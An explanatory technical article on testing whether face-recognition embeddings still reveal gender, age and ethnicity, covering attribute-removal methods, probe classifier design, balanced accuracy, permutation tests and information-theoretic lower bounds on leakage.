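# Testing whether encoded face images still reveal gender, age and ethnicity

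## What it would mean for a face embedding to be blind to an attribute

Face recognition software uses a trained neural network, the encoder, to convert each face image into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. It then compares these embeddings rather than the images' pixels. Some papers call an embedding a "latent representation", or a "template" if a system keeps it on file. Phone unlocking, border control and police searches all use embeddings. An embedding is supposed to identify a person, but it usually also contains information about their gender, approximate age and ethnicity, which the operator never asked for. Researchers call these attributes soft biometrics because they describe a person without uniquely identifying them.

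Many published methods are said to remove one of these attributes from the embedding while preserving identity. Whether any of them succeeds depends on how success is defined, and the claims vary greatly in strength.

### From photograph to embedding

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes the training recipe behind many of the encoders that researchers now test for leaked attributes. Software locates five points on the face and uses them to produce a standard crop of 112 × 112 pixels. A convolutional network turns the crop into a vector of 512 numbers. The recipe scales this vector to a fixed length, so every face becomes a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions.

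During training the network has one extra layer, which holds a reference vector for each person in the training set (some 85,000 people in one of the datasets they used). Let θ_j be the angle between the embedding and the reference vector of person j, and let y be the person actually in the picture. The loss for that picture is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

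with s = 64 and m = 0.5. Training lowers L by turning the embedding towards the right person's vector and away from everyone else's. The margin m makes this harder on purpose. An embedding 30° from its own reference vector has a cosine of 0.87, but the loss counts it as 0.52, so training keeps pulling pictures of one person closer together. The only labels in the formula are identities. Afterwards the engineers discard the reference vectors and keep the network, which can embed people it never met in training.

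The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A verification system decides that two images show the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more rightful users. Researchers therefore fix the false match rate, the share of different-person pairs that pass the threshold, and report the true match rate, the share of same-person pairs that pass it.

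*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,638,932 different-person comparisons and 19,557 same-person ones for the benchmark IJB-C, which holds photographs and video frames of 3,531 public figures. At a false match rate of 10⁻³, about 15,600 of the different-person comparisons are wrongly accepted. The paper's unmodified ArcFace encoder accepts 97.6% of the same-person comparisons at that rate, and 96.3% at 10⁻⁴. A removal method has to stay near those figures to be of practical use. Some earlier work reported verification only at a false match rate of 10⁻¹, which means accepting one in ten different-person comparisons, too many for a border gate.

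### What the labels stand for

To test whether an embedding reveals gender, age or ethnicity, someone must first record those attributes for the people in the pictures.

Gender labels are nearly always binary. In FACET, a dataset labeled by human annotators, fewer than 1% of the perceived-gender labels are "nonbinary". Öztürk and colleagues took their labels from records that accompany datasets of named people. Where no record exists, annotators or software judge gender from the image. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large collection of web images, states that a picture supports a label of perceived gender, not of self-identified gender or biological sex.

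Studies record age in years or in bands, and the bands vary. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) sorted one dataset into ages 3–22, 23–40, 41–59 and 60–76. For the Chicago Face Database, which gives no actual ages, it sorted rated ages into 17–24, 25–27, 28–32 and 33–56. Telling a 24-year-old from a 26-year-old is much harder than telling a child from a pensioner, but both tasks appear in results tables as "age".

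Ethnicity is the least settled of the three attributes, and even the terminology varies, with the literature using "race" and "ethnicity" almost interchangeably. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) defines seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers labeled each face, and the researchers kept a label if two of them agreed. If all three differed, three more workers labeled the face, and the researchers dropped the image if those workers did not agree either. They then trained a model on the resulting labels and rechecked by hand every face for which the model's prediction differed from the label.

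Many ethnicity results come from the test set Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which has four groups. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018) selected Asians and Indians by the nationality listed for celebrities in an online database. It selected Caucasians and Africans by running Face++, a commercial face analysis service, with manual checks where the service's confidence was low. A test on RFW therefore partly measures agreement with another face classifier. Öztürk and colleagues adopted the same four groups and annotated two more datasets themselves. RFW has no group for Middle Eastern or Hispanic people, so they counted such people in IJB-C as Caucasian.

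The same category name may mean different things in different datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained one classifier on each of four datasets with the same four groups. The classifier trained on RFW agreed with 93.0% of held-out RFW labels but only 74.8% of FairFace labels. To test whether too little data explained the drop, they split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same dataset mostly still agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, which suggests that the datasets have conflicting rules for assigning people to groups. Agreement also varied by ethnicity. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, the four original classifiers reached 0.96 for Korean faces, 0.47 for Filipino and 0.35 for Balochi, on small samples of about 30 faces each.

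Asking people directly avoids the guesswork. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected self-reported pronouns, ancestry and age in years from 1,981 people. But incentives can influence what people report. The Brazilian benchmark *UFPR-PEs* (2026) uses the race or colour that politicians officially declare, and its makers warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what candidates declare.

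A claim that an attribute has been removed from an embedding applies only to the particular label used. An embedding could be independent of RFW's "Asian" category and still separate Koreans from Filipinos, because independence from a coarse label does not imply independence from a finer one.

### Attributes that nobody trained for

The broadest survey of what embeddings contain is *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a neural network to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings of two encoders, FaceNet (128 numbers) and ArcFace (512), using labels from two photograph collections, CelebA and LFW. They tested it on people absent from its training data and measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class predicted correctly, averaged over the classes. On a two-class attribute, always guessing the same class scores 50%, however unbalanced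 the dataset.

The researchers called an attribute easily predictable if its score passed 90%, and predictable if it passed 90% only on the half of predictions in which the network was most confident. Thirty-nine attributes were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. On CelebA, gender reached 98.9% from FaceNet embeddings and 98.4% from ArcFace ones. The label "young" scored lower, at 85.5% and 83.6%. Hats reached 95.4% and 92.8%, which is surprising because a good encoder should recognise people with or without one. The LFW figures need more caution because the labels began as an older classifier's scores, and the researchers then cleaned them by hand, discarding about half, including the doubtful cases.

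Newer tests have used far more data. Öztürk and colleagues trained four families of classifier on the embeddings of up to 3.1 million labelled images of 8,631 people, then tested them on different people, 3,527 from IJB-C for gender and 10,877 from RFW for ethnicity. With no removal method, the best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 96.0% for gender (chance is 50%) and 90.0% for four-group ethnicity (chance is 25%). Those figures are the baseline for any claim to have removed either attribute. The study did not test age, but Kaushik and colleagues report that age also leaks from the embeddings of ArcFace and of a second encoder, AdaFace.

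In the 2020 survey, the network predicted the label "Indian" from ArcFace embeddings of LFW photographs with a balanced accuracy of 50.2%, which is about chance. This result does not show that ArcFace fails to encode the category. On FaceNet embeddings of the same photographs, the network scored 85.2%, and the 2026 average of 90.0% over four groups also comes from an ArcFace encoder. An average that high requires the classifier to recognise at least 60% of each group, including Indians. Terhörst and colleagues had themselves warned that a classifier can fail because the pattern is absent, because it is too complex for the model, or because there is too little training data.

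### Why remove an attribute, and how

Someone who supplies a photograph for recognition has not agreed to demographic profiling. But anyone who steals or receives the stored embeddings can train a classifier to infer that person's gender, age and ethnicity, and so can a cloud service that does the matching for a client.

EU law adds a reason specific to ethnicity. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, part of the General Data Protection Regulation, prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and age are not among the seven special categories listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data*. The EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In 2022 it held that the prohibition also covers data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, such as a partner's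 name published online, which can disclose a person's sexual orientation, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* discusses that judgment and two other recent ones on the line between ordinary and sensitive data. None of them concerned face embeddings, but an embedding from which a classifier can read ethnicity with 90% balanced accuracy looks like sensitive data under this reading.

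A face embedding with ethnicity removed would still fall under Article 9, because the article also covers biometric data processed to uniquely identify a person, and face embeddings are made to identify people.

Most removal methods convert finished embeddings into protected ones, because retraining the encoder would change every stored embedding and force every user to enrol again. The simplest methods, such as IVE and Multi-IVE, rank the embedding's coordinates or principal components by how much they help predict the attribute, then delete the highest-ranked. Linear projection, as in INLP and LEACE, removes the directions along which a linear classifier can tell the groups apart. Adversarial training, used in SensitiveNets, PASS and TEMPER, trains a transform of the embedding to make an attribute classifier fail, while training the classifier alongside it. A split autoencoder such as PFRNet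 separates the embedding into an identity code and an attribute code, and the system stores only the identity code. Other methods shuffle blocks of the embedding's coordinates (PE-MIU) or add random noise, without targeting the attribute. Encryption stores the embedding as a ciphertext, and homomorphic schemes let a server compute similarities without decrypting it.

### Strict blindness and weaker claims

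In everyday speech, a system is "gender-blind" if nobody tells it the gender. Every encoder described so far meets that standard, yet gender can still be read from the embedding with 96.0% balanced accuracy. Kärkkäinen and Joo noted that most commercial providers had stopped offering a race classifier by 2019, during a period when several products had caused racial scandals. Withdrawing the classifier limits which predictions customers can request but doesn't change the embeddings.

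The strict sense is statistical. Write R for the embedding and C for the attribute. The embedding is blind to the attribute if the two are independent, which means that embeddings have the same distribution whatever the value of the attribute:

$$p(R\mid C=c)=p(R\mid C=c')\quad\text{for all values } c, c'.$$

If this holds, the mutual information between R and C is zero, and no method, with any amount of data or computing power, can predict the attribute better than by guessing from its overall frequencies. An embedding that identified everyone perfectly could not meet this strict condition, because identifying a person also determines their gender label.

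Independence also depends on the population, so a claim of blindness is incomplete unless it names one. An embedding that recorded only lipstick would predict gender well in CelebA, where Terhörst and colleagues found that lipstick goes mostly with the female label, but it would be blind to gender in a population whose men and women wore lipstick equally often. Öztürk and colleagues similarly note that, for their own method, independence in the balanced training batches would not imply independence in the test data.

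Papers on attribute removal rarely show that the embedding is independent of the attribute. A weaker claim is that no predictor in a given class beats a constant guess, and this claim is stronger when the class is larger. Encryption supports a claim of this kind, but only against attackers who lack the key and have realistic computing power, and only if the cipher is hard to break. Anyone with the key can recover everything in the original embedding. For linear predictors, the claim can be proved exactly, and LEACE achieves it directly with a formula. The proof doesn't cover predictors that can draw curved boundaries between groups, because linear predictors draw only flat ones.

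The weakest claim is that no attack tried so far has worked. It is not strictly weaker than linear erasure, because the attacks may include powerful nonlinear classifiers that would detect information a linear guarantee misses. But it does not rule out success by another classifier, or by the same classifier with more training data, as the label "Indian" showed. The attacks tried are also usually few. In the studies of finished embeddings that Öztürk and colleagues review, researchers measured leakage with a single classifier or took the best of three or four, so the result depends on which classifiers they chose and how well they trained them.

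## How a probe classifier is trained, scored and compared with chance

Researchers usually attack an embedding with a probe, a classifier trained on fixed embeddings to predict an attribute and then tested on people who were not in the training data. Papers that treat the probe as an adversary call it an attacker. The score depends on the embedding, the probe's training, the people tested and how the errors are counted.

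### From a finished method to a score

A probing experiment starts with a finished removal method. The researcher freezes the encoder and the method, because an attacker steals embeddings from a system that no longer changes and can study them for as long as necessary. The researcher then passes labelled photographs through both to get protected embeddings, each labelled with a gender, age or ethnicity. The researcher divides the people in the photographs into a training group and a test group, trains several kinds of probe on the first and scores them on the second. The researcher should report the highest score, since an attacker can use whichever probe works best.

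*Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, by Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), proposed a standard for these steps. They criticized most earlier studies for assuming an attacker with few resources and little knowledge of the protection. Their protocols follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which a system must stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. The attacker therefore trains the probe on embeddings that the removal method has already changed. A probe trained only on ordinary embeddings might fail just because the method had moved the attribute to a different part of the vector.

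The recommended baseline probes are random forests, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and logistic regression. The researcher trains each one twice, once on the original embeddings and once on the protected ones, and tests both versions on the same people.

The strict version of the protocol needs five separate groups of people: two to train and tune the removal method, two to train and tune the probes, and one for the final test. Few datasets are large enough, so a loose version trains the probes on the same people as the removal method. But a method may hide the attribute better in the embeddings it was fitted to than in new ones, so a probe trained only on those embeddings may learn less than it could. Three groups are enough for methods that need no training, such as block shuffling.

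Every version keeps all images of one person in the same group. A person's gender and ethnicity labels are the same in every photograph, and a good encoder places those photographs close together. If they were split between groups, a probe could score well by memorising which region belongs to which person, without finding anything that women's embeddings have in common.

Öztürk and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. On embeddings protected by TEMPER, one probe predicted gender with 88.7% accuracy for the people it had trained on. On new people its balanced accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a TEMPER setting that keeps more dimensions, the figures were 95.5% and 54.1%. If the researchers had split the data by image, with pictures of each person in both the training and test sets, they would probably have got a result near the higher figures and judged the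 method a failure. The higher figures describe a real risk only for people whose labelled embeddings the attacker already holds, and that attacker can match the embeddings directly without a probe.

### The design of the 2026 comparison

Öztürk and colleagues tested TEMPER, ten earlier removal methods and two label-free controls with the same design. The controls shorten the embedding without using attribute labels, so they show how much leakage disappears because the embedding contains fewer numbers.

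The researchers used VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of public figures, to train every method that needs training, and then trained the probes on the protected embeddings of the same photographs. This reuse resembles the loose protocol of 2020, but the test people came from other datasets, IJB-C for gender and RFW for ethnicity. They excluded 4 people from IJB-C and 552 from RFW who shared a name with someone in the training data. From IJB-C they took at most ten face crops per person, 33,584 in all, so that people with many video frames would not dominate the score. From RFW they used all 38,676 remaining images.

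They trained four families of probe:

| Probe | How it separates the groups | Labelled embeddings used |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Flat boundaries | All, about 3.1 million |
| Multilayer perceptron | Curved boundaries, from a neural network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units | All, about 3.1 million |
| Nearest neighbours | A vote among the 1, 11 or 51 most similar embeddings | 1,000,000 |
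| Support vector classifier | Curved boundaries, from similarities to selected training examples | 86,000 |

The nearest-neighbour vote needs a correction because 77% of the VGGFace2 images with an ethnicity label are labelled Caucasian and only 6% are labelled Asian. Suppose that 35 of the 51 nearest neighbours are Caucasian and 8 are Asian. The raw vote gives Caucasian, but 8 is far more than the 3 Asian neighbours expected by chance, while 35 is fewer than the expected 39. The researchers therefore also tried dividing each group's votes by its share of the data. On embeddings reduced to the 42 directions along which they vary most, this raised the balanced accuracy for ethnicity from 26.6%, which is close to chance, to 37.6%.

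No type of probe was strongest in every test. On unprotected embeddings, nearest neighbours with corrected votes gave the best result for gender, and the perceptron gave the best for ethnicity. Across 196 settings of the earlier methods, each a single method at one strength, the perceptron was strongest in 127 and the support vector classifier in 46. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four probes, was strongest in 14 of the 41 TEMPER settings that trained most strongly against the attribute. TEMPER trains against a neural network and a linear classifier together, but a newly trained linear probe still sometimes detected information about the attribute that the perceptron missed.

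The study calls leakage "near chance" if the highest balanced accuracy is at most 52.5% for gender or 27.5% for ethnicity.

### How a badly built probe makes an embedding look safe

A low score can come from a fault in the probe. To demonstrate this, Öztürk and colleagues trained a deliberately weak perceptron without two ordinary precautions.

One precaution is to standardise the inputs. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the average over the training set and divides by the standard deviation:

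$$z_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}_j}{\text{sd}_j}.$$

Standardising the embeddings neither adds nor removes information, because anyone can undo it. But it matters greatly if a removal method has squeezed all the embeddings into a narrow cone. Their coordinates then differ only in the later decimal places, and a network trained in the usual way may treat them as identical. Standardising stretches these differences to a normal size.

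The other precaution is to weight the classes so that errors on a small group count as much in total as errors on a large one. Without weights, the Caucasian images in VGGFace2 have about twelve times the influence of the Asian ones, and a network can reduce its training loss by predicting the majority group for ambiguous images.

An experimental variant of TEMPER produced embeddings packed tightly around one direction. On these, the weak probe labelled every IJB-C face male, for a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, while the properly built perceptron reached 70.4%. The weak probe also failed to learn its training data, where its accuracy was 58.6%, the same as the share of male images.

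The other failure was harder to notice. On embeddings from which the method IVE had deleted 480 of 512 coordinates, the weak probe classified ethnicity with 89.3% accuracy in training, well above the 77% it would get from always predicting "Caucasian". On RFW, where each group makes up about a quarter of the images, it classified 96.1% of the faces as Caucasian. Its balanced accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 40.4% for the proper perceptron.

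Both weak scores would have counted as near chance under the study's own thresholds. The two networks also differed in width and some training settings, so the missing precautions may not explain the whole gap. A researcher can catch failures like these by checking how often the probe predicts each class and whether it can learn the training set.

### Accuracy and its alternatives

Plain accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. It depends on the mix of people in the test set, because a probe that always gives the commonest answer scores whatever share that answer has. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence, because each of the K classes counts equally however many people it has:

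$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct predictions in class }c}{\text{people in class }c}.$$

The 2020 protocols recommend balanced accuracy for this reason. They also offer the suppression rate as a single number for how much a method has removed:

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{protected accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The suppression rate has the same faults as the accuracy it uses. For example, a test set might contain 800 men and 200 women, and a probe might originally classify 95% of each group correctly. After method A, the probe classifies everyone as male. After method B, it still correctly identifies 75% of the men and 75% of the women.

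| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Suppression rate from accuracy | Suppression rate from balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% | – | – |
| Method A | 80% | 50% | 15.8% | 47.4% |
| Method B | 75% | 75% | 21.1% | 21.1% |

The probe learned nothing usable under A, but it still classifies three in four people correctly under B. Even so, B scores as more protective than A on plain accuracy and on the suppression rate computed from it.

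The original study of DVPF, a removal method that passes each embedding through a noisy encoder, reported 84.8% accuracy for gender on the Morph dataset. Öztürk and colleagues worked out that the majority gender makes up about 84.6% of that dataset. The probe may have given nearly everyone the majority label, or it may have been right about 85% of the time for each gender, and plain accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

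Even with balanced accuracy, suppression rates are hard to compare between attributes, because removing an attribute completely does not give a rate of 100%. If gender accuracy falls from 96.0% on unprotected embeddings to the chance level of 50%, the suppression rate is 47.9%. If ethnicity accuracy falls from 90.0% to its chance level of 25%, the rate is 72.2%. Reporting the original score, the protected score and the chance level is clearer.

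The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a probe ranks people rather than how often it classifies them correctly. For gender, it is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, whatever the proportions of men and women. A probe that labels everyone male can still have a high AUC if its "female" scores are slightly higher for women, and an attacker could move the cutoff to tell women and men apart. With more than two classes, researchers compute the AUC for each class against the rest and average the results.

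Kaushik and colleagues report accuracy, suppression rate and AUC for age on CelebSet, which has about 72,000 images of only 80 people. The band 23–40 makes up 59.8% of the images. Their probe reached 87.7% accuracy on unprotected ArcFace embeddings. After they added strong random noise it scored 59.2%, about the same as always answering 23–40, and after they encrypted the embeddings it scored 6.1%. The suppression rates are 0.32 for noise and 0.93 for encryption, which makes encryption look almost three times as effective. But the AUC is 0.52 with noise and 0.46 with encryption, which suggests that the probe learned almost nothing in either case. The accuracies differ because a failed probe still assigns every image to a band, and the bands differ in size. Putting nearly every image in the band 3–22, which has 7.3% of them, would give a score close to the 6.1% seen with encryption. The researchers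 suspected that class imbalance explained some of their near-ideal results. Encryption does have an advantage over noise here, because the noise also cut face identification to 1.3%, but the suppression rate for age does not measure that advantage.

Terhörst and colleagues also suggest a coefficient that compares the privacy gained with the recognition performance lost. It is the relative increase in the probe's error minus the relative increase in the recognition error. If the gender error rises from 4% to 48% and the recognition error from 2% to 20%, the coefficient is 11 − 9 = 2. If the original gender error had been 2%, the same protected embedding would have scored 23 − 9 = 14. The coefficient thus depends strongly on how accurately the probe could predict gender from the unprotected embedding. The plot they recommend is more informative because it shows the recognition error and the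 strongest probe's error on separate axes.

### Measuring leakage of age

Gender and ethnicity are categories in these datasets, but age is a number. A researcher can group ages into bands and train an ordinary classifier, or train the probe to predict age as a number.

Age bands make the result easy to compare with chance, but they discard the size of each error. If a boundary falls at 30, mistaking a 29-year-old for a 30-year-old counts the same as mistaking a 5-year-old for a 45-year-old. Accuracies are also not comparable between studies that use different bands.

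A researcher can also score age predictions by their mean absolute error, the average number of years between the predicted and true ages. If the labels give only an age band, the researcher can measure the error from the band's midpoint, but this is less precise because a 31-year-old in the 30–49 band counts as 39.5.

When a probe's error is measured in years, the chance level is the average error from guessing the same age for everyone, without using the embedding. Guessing the median age makes this error as small as possible. For five people aged 20, 22, 24, 30 and 64, always guessing the median, 24, gives an average error of 10.4 years, compared with 12.8 for always guessing the mean, 32. A probe with an average error of 11 years would do better than guessing the mean but worse than guessing the median, so its score would not show that the embeddings reveal age.

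This chance level varies greatly between datasets. The best constant guess would miss by about 10 years on average if ages were spread evenly from 17 to 56, and by 29 years if they were spread evenly from 0 to 116. A probe error of 9 years would therefore mean almost no leakage in the first case and a great deal in the second.

Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues ran a relatively careful test of age in *Multi-IVE*, a 2023 study of a method that deletes the features most useful for predicting sex, age and ethnicity together. They chose the features on one dataset and tested age on another, UTKFace, using 6,000 people with equal numbers aged 0–29, 30–49 and 50 or over. The equal groups make chance one third and plain accuracy the same as balanced accuracy. They used one image per person, so nobody can appear in both the training and test sets. They trained probes on 70% of the people and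 tested them on the rest, retraining as they deleted more features and repeating everything with ten random seeds.

On ArcFace embeddings, a perceptron still predicted the age band with about 60% accuracy after the method had deleted some 400 of 512 features, by which point recognition was noticeably worse. Deleting features in random order worked just as well as deleting them by importance. The researchers then rewrote the embeddings in terms of principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and deleted components instead. After 300 deletions, age accuracy was 61%. Deleting components by importance lowered prediction accuracy more than deleting them at random, but it also caused more recognition errors.

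With almost all components removed, the perceptron's average accuracy over the three attributes was 42.8%. Chance is 38.9%, the average of one half for sex and one third each for age and ethnicity. Recognition was then nearly useless, with an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false rejection rates are equal) of 34.5%.

Melzi and colleagues compared the perceptron with three other probes: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and an ensemble of decision trees. The perceptron performed best until about 300 components had been removed, after which the two linear probes did better. Choosing a probe by its performance on the original embeddings would therefore have understated the leakage from the most heavily protected ones.

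Öztürk and colleagues later re-tested Multi-IVE on gender and ethnicity, but not on age. With 384 components deleted, their best probe still reached 75.2% for gender. Keeping only the 42 leading components, without using gender labels, lowered this to 70.7% and gave slightly better face recognition.

Kaushik and colleagues give more recent figures for age. On CelebSet, age accuracy for ArcFace embeddings barely fell when they compressed the embeddings to 64 numbers (85.9%) or applied PolyProtect (85.0%), which transforms each embedding using polynomials specific to the user. These figures need caution because elsewhere the paper reports an age accuracy of 66.9% for PolyProtect with the same encoder and dataset.

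On the Chicago Face Database, their probe assigned unprotected ArcFace embeddings to the right age band 94.4% of the time. Two of the bands span only three and five years, so this accuracy would be remarkable for strangers' faces. The paper describes no split by person, and a probe trained on other pictures of the same people could achieve it by recognising them. After the researchers added noise, accuracy on this dataset was 58.7%, about twice the share of the largest band, but the AUC was 0.50, exactly chance, which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy. The results make it likely that age survives compression and PolyProtect, but they don't reliably show how accurately an attacker could tell a stranger's age.

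### What luck alone would produce

If an embedding held no trace of gender, a probe's score would average 50% over many tests but would rarely be exactly 50% in any one. If a test has 3,527 people, about half of them women, and the probe guesses each person's gender as if by coin toss, the standard error of its balanced accuracy (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 0.5/√3527, or 0.84 percentage points.

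Reporting only the strongest of several probes turns this noise into an upward bias, because the highest score tends to come from the luckiest probe. If eight independent probes each guessed at random between two equally likely classes, the highest score would average about 51.2%. Real probes learn from the same data and often make the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller. Öztürk and colleagues take the highest of nine scores, six of which come from variants of nearest neighbours. At one setting, DVPF leaves almost no information of any kind in the embedding, yet the highest gender score was still 50.5%.

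To estimate what scores chance alone could produce in their data, the researchers ran a permutation test. They kept the probes' predictions fixed, shuffled the true labels and again took the highest score. Shuffling destroys any link between embedding and attribute, but it preserves the number of people in each class and the probes' tendency to agree. The scores from 1,000 shuffles formed a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if the embeddings revealed nothing about the attribute.

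Labels were shuffled between people rather than between images, so all pictures of one person still shared a label. Otherwise, ten pictures of one man would have counted as ten independent pieces of evidence. In the coin-toss example, treating all 33,584 crops as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.84 to 0.27 percentage points, which would make chance variation look like leakage.

The researchers applied the test to the 179 settings with the lowest leakage and recorded the score that only 2.5% of the shuffles exceeded in each setting. This score ranged from 50.0% to 51.4% for gender and from 25.4% to 25.7% for ethnicity. It differs between settings because it depends on the probes' predictions. If the gender probes gave everyone the same answer, every shuffle would score exactly 50%.

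The near-chance thresholds of 52.5% and 27.5% lie above all these percentiles, so an embedding can count as near chance and still leak detectably. Only four TEMPER settings, two for gender and two for ethnicity, scored no higher than chance could explain. Every other TEMPER setting scored above its own percentile, some slightly and others by a very large margin. With 256 dimensions, gender leakage never fell below 95.5%. For the four exceptions, the test shows only that these particular probes detected no leakage, because it reuses their predictions and a probe gives only a lower bound on the information in an embedding.

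### What a score above chance establishes

If a probe scores clearly above chance on people outside its training data, the embedding and the attribute are statistically dependent in the population tested, which refutes any claim of strict blindness there. The score doesn't show which property of the face or photograph the probe used. Melzi and colleagues point out that sex and age correlate strongly with other things embeddings record, such as beards and accessories. A probe for gender may be using hair length, and a probe for age may be using glasses.

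An attacker who infers gender from long hair is still right about most people, so relying on that cue often makes no difference to the person whose embedding has leaked. But the probe's score may not hold for a population where more men have long hair.

The source of the images is a more troublesome cue. If the pictures of one ethnic group came mainly from one website, with its own typical lighting or compression, a probe could score well by recognising the website rather than ethnicity. Melzi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on parts of the same dataset, so their design does not rule this out. Öztürk and colleagues trained on VGGFace2 and tested on another dataset, where quirks peculiar to VGGFace2 would not help. But such probes can also miss cues specific to the people under test, and probes trained on that population did find more leakage in TEMPER's embeddings.

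A researcher can test whether a probe depends on a cue by scoring it only on people who share that cue. If it still predicts gender well when everyone in the test has short hair, it must be using something besides hair length.

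## What a prediction score says about the information in an embedding

With information theory, a probe's score can be converted into a lower bound, in bits, on the information an embedding contains about an attribute such as gender. A successful probe therefore proves much more than a failed one, which may have missed information that is there.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let C be the attribute and R the embedding. The entropy of C measures how uncertain an observer is about the attribute before seeing the embedding:

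$$H(C)=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. Entropy is lower when some classes are more common than others, because an observer can guess correctly more often. In the Morph dataset, the majority gender makes up about 84.6% of the data, so the entropy of gender is only 0.62 bits.

Once the observer sees an embedding r, the probabilities change from p(c) to p(c | r), and these have an entropy of their own. Its average over all embeddings is the conditional entropy:

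$$H(C\mid R)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(C\mid R)\right].$$

The mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(C;R)=H(C)-H(C\mid R).$$

It lies between zero and H(C), and it is zero exactly when the embedding is blind to the attribute in the strict sense.

Suppose, for example, that women and men are equally common. Half of all embeddings reveal the person's gender with certainty, and each of the other half is equally likely to belong to a woman or a man. The conditional entropy is then 0.5 bits, and so is the mutual information. The best possible probe gets the first half right and guesses on the second, so its accuracy is 75%.

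### Why log loss gives only a lower bound

Most probes output a probability q(c | r) for each class. The log loss for one person is −log₂ q(c | r), where c is the person's true class. It is 0 if the probe gave the true class a probability of 100%, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and 6.6 bits if it gave 1%. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability p inside the logarithm splits the expected loss into two parts:

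$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(C\mid R)\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(C\mid R)\right]}_{H(C\mid R)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(C\mid R)}{q(C\mid R)}\right]}_{\text{the probe's error}}.$$

The error term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It can't be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, every embedding r satisfies

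$$\sum_c p(c\mid r)\log_2\frac{p(c\mid r)}{q(c\mid r)}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_c\left(p(c\mid r)-q(c\mid r)\right)=0,$$

because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The expected loss is therefore at least H(C | R), which gives

$$I(C;R)\;\ge\;H(C)-\text{expected log loss}.$$

Öztürk and colleagues prove this bound in their 2026 comparison and show that standardising the probe's inputs does not affect it. The researcher must train the probe on people who are not in the test set and calculate the entropy and the loss for the same population.

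The formula never gives an upper bound, because the size of the error term depends on the true probabilities p(c | r), which nobody knows for a vector of 512 numbers. In the example above, a badly trained probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of 1 bit. The formula then gives a lower bound of zero bits, although the embedding contains half a bit.

Overconfidence also weakens the lower bound on information. Suppose two probes make identical predictions and are right 90% of the time on two balanced classes. If one always assigns its prediction a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.53 bits. If the other always assigns 99%, its loss is 0.68 bits and the bound is only 0.32 bits.

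### From balanced accuracy to bits

Studies of face embeddings usually report accuracy rather than log loss. Fano's inequality converts it. Suppose an observer knows only the probe's guess Ĉ, which is wrong with probability P. To find the true class, the observer still has to learn whether the guess is wrong, which takes h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1−P) log₂(1−P) bits on average. If it is wrong, the observer must also learn which of the other K − 1 classes is right, which takes at most log₂(K−1) bits. The guess comes from the embedding, so it can't contain more information about the attribute than the embedding does. Therefore

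$$H(C\mid R)\;\le\;H(C\mid\hat C)\;\le\;h(P)+P\log_2(K-1).$$

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the probe would have if all K classes were equally common, and in that population the entropy is log₂ K. With a balanced accuracy of a, the guarantee is

$$I(C;R)\;\ge\;\log_2K-h(1-a)-(1-a)\log_2(K-1).$$

Probes predicted gender from unprotected ArcFace embeddings with 96.0% accuracy. Since h(0.04) is 0.24, the embeddings contain at least 0.76 of the 1 bit of information about gender. Accuracy on four ethnic groups was 90.0%, so the embeddings contain at least 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 of the 2 bits about ethnicity.

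| Balanced accuracy | Classes | Information guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 96.0% | 2 | 0.76 of 1 bit |
| 75.0% | 2 | 0.19 of 1 bit |
| 52.5% | 2 | 0.002 of 1 bit |
| 50.0% | 2 | 0 |
| 90.0% | 4 | 1.37 of 2 bits |
| 27.5% | 4 | 0.002 of 2 bits |
| 25.0% | 4 | 0 |

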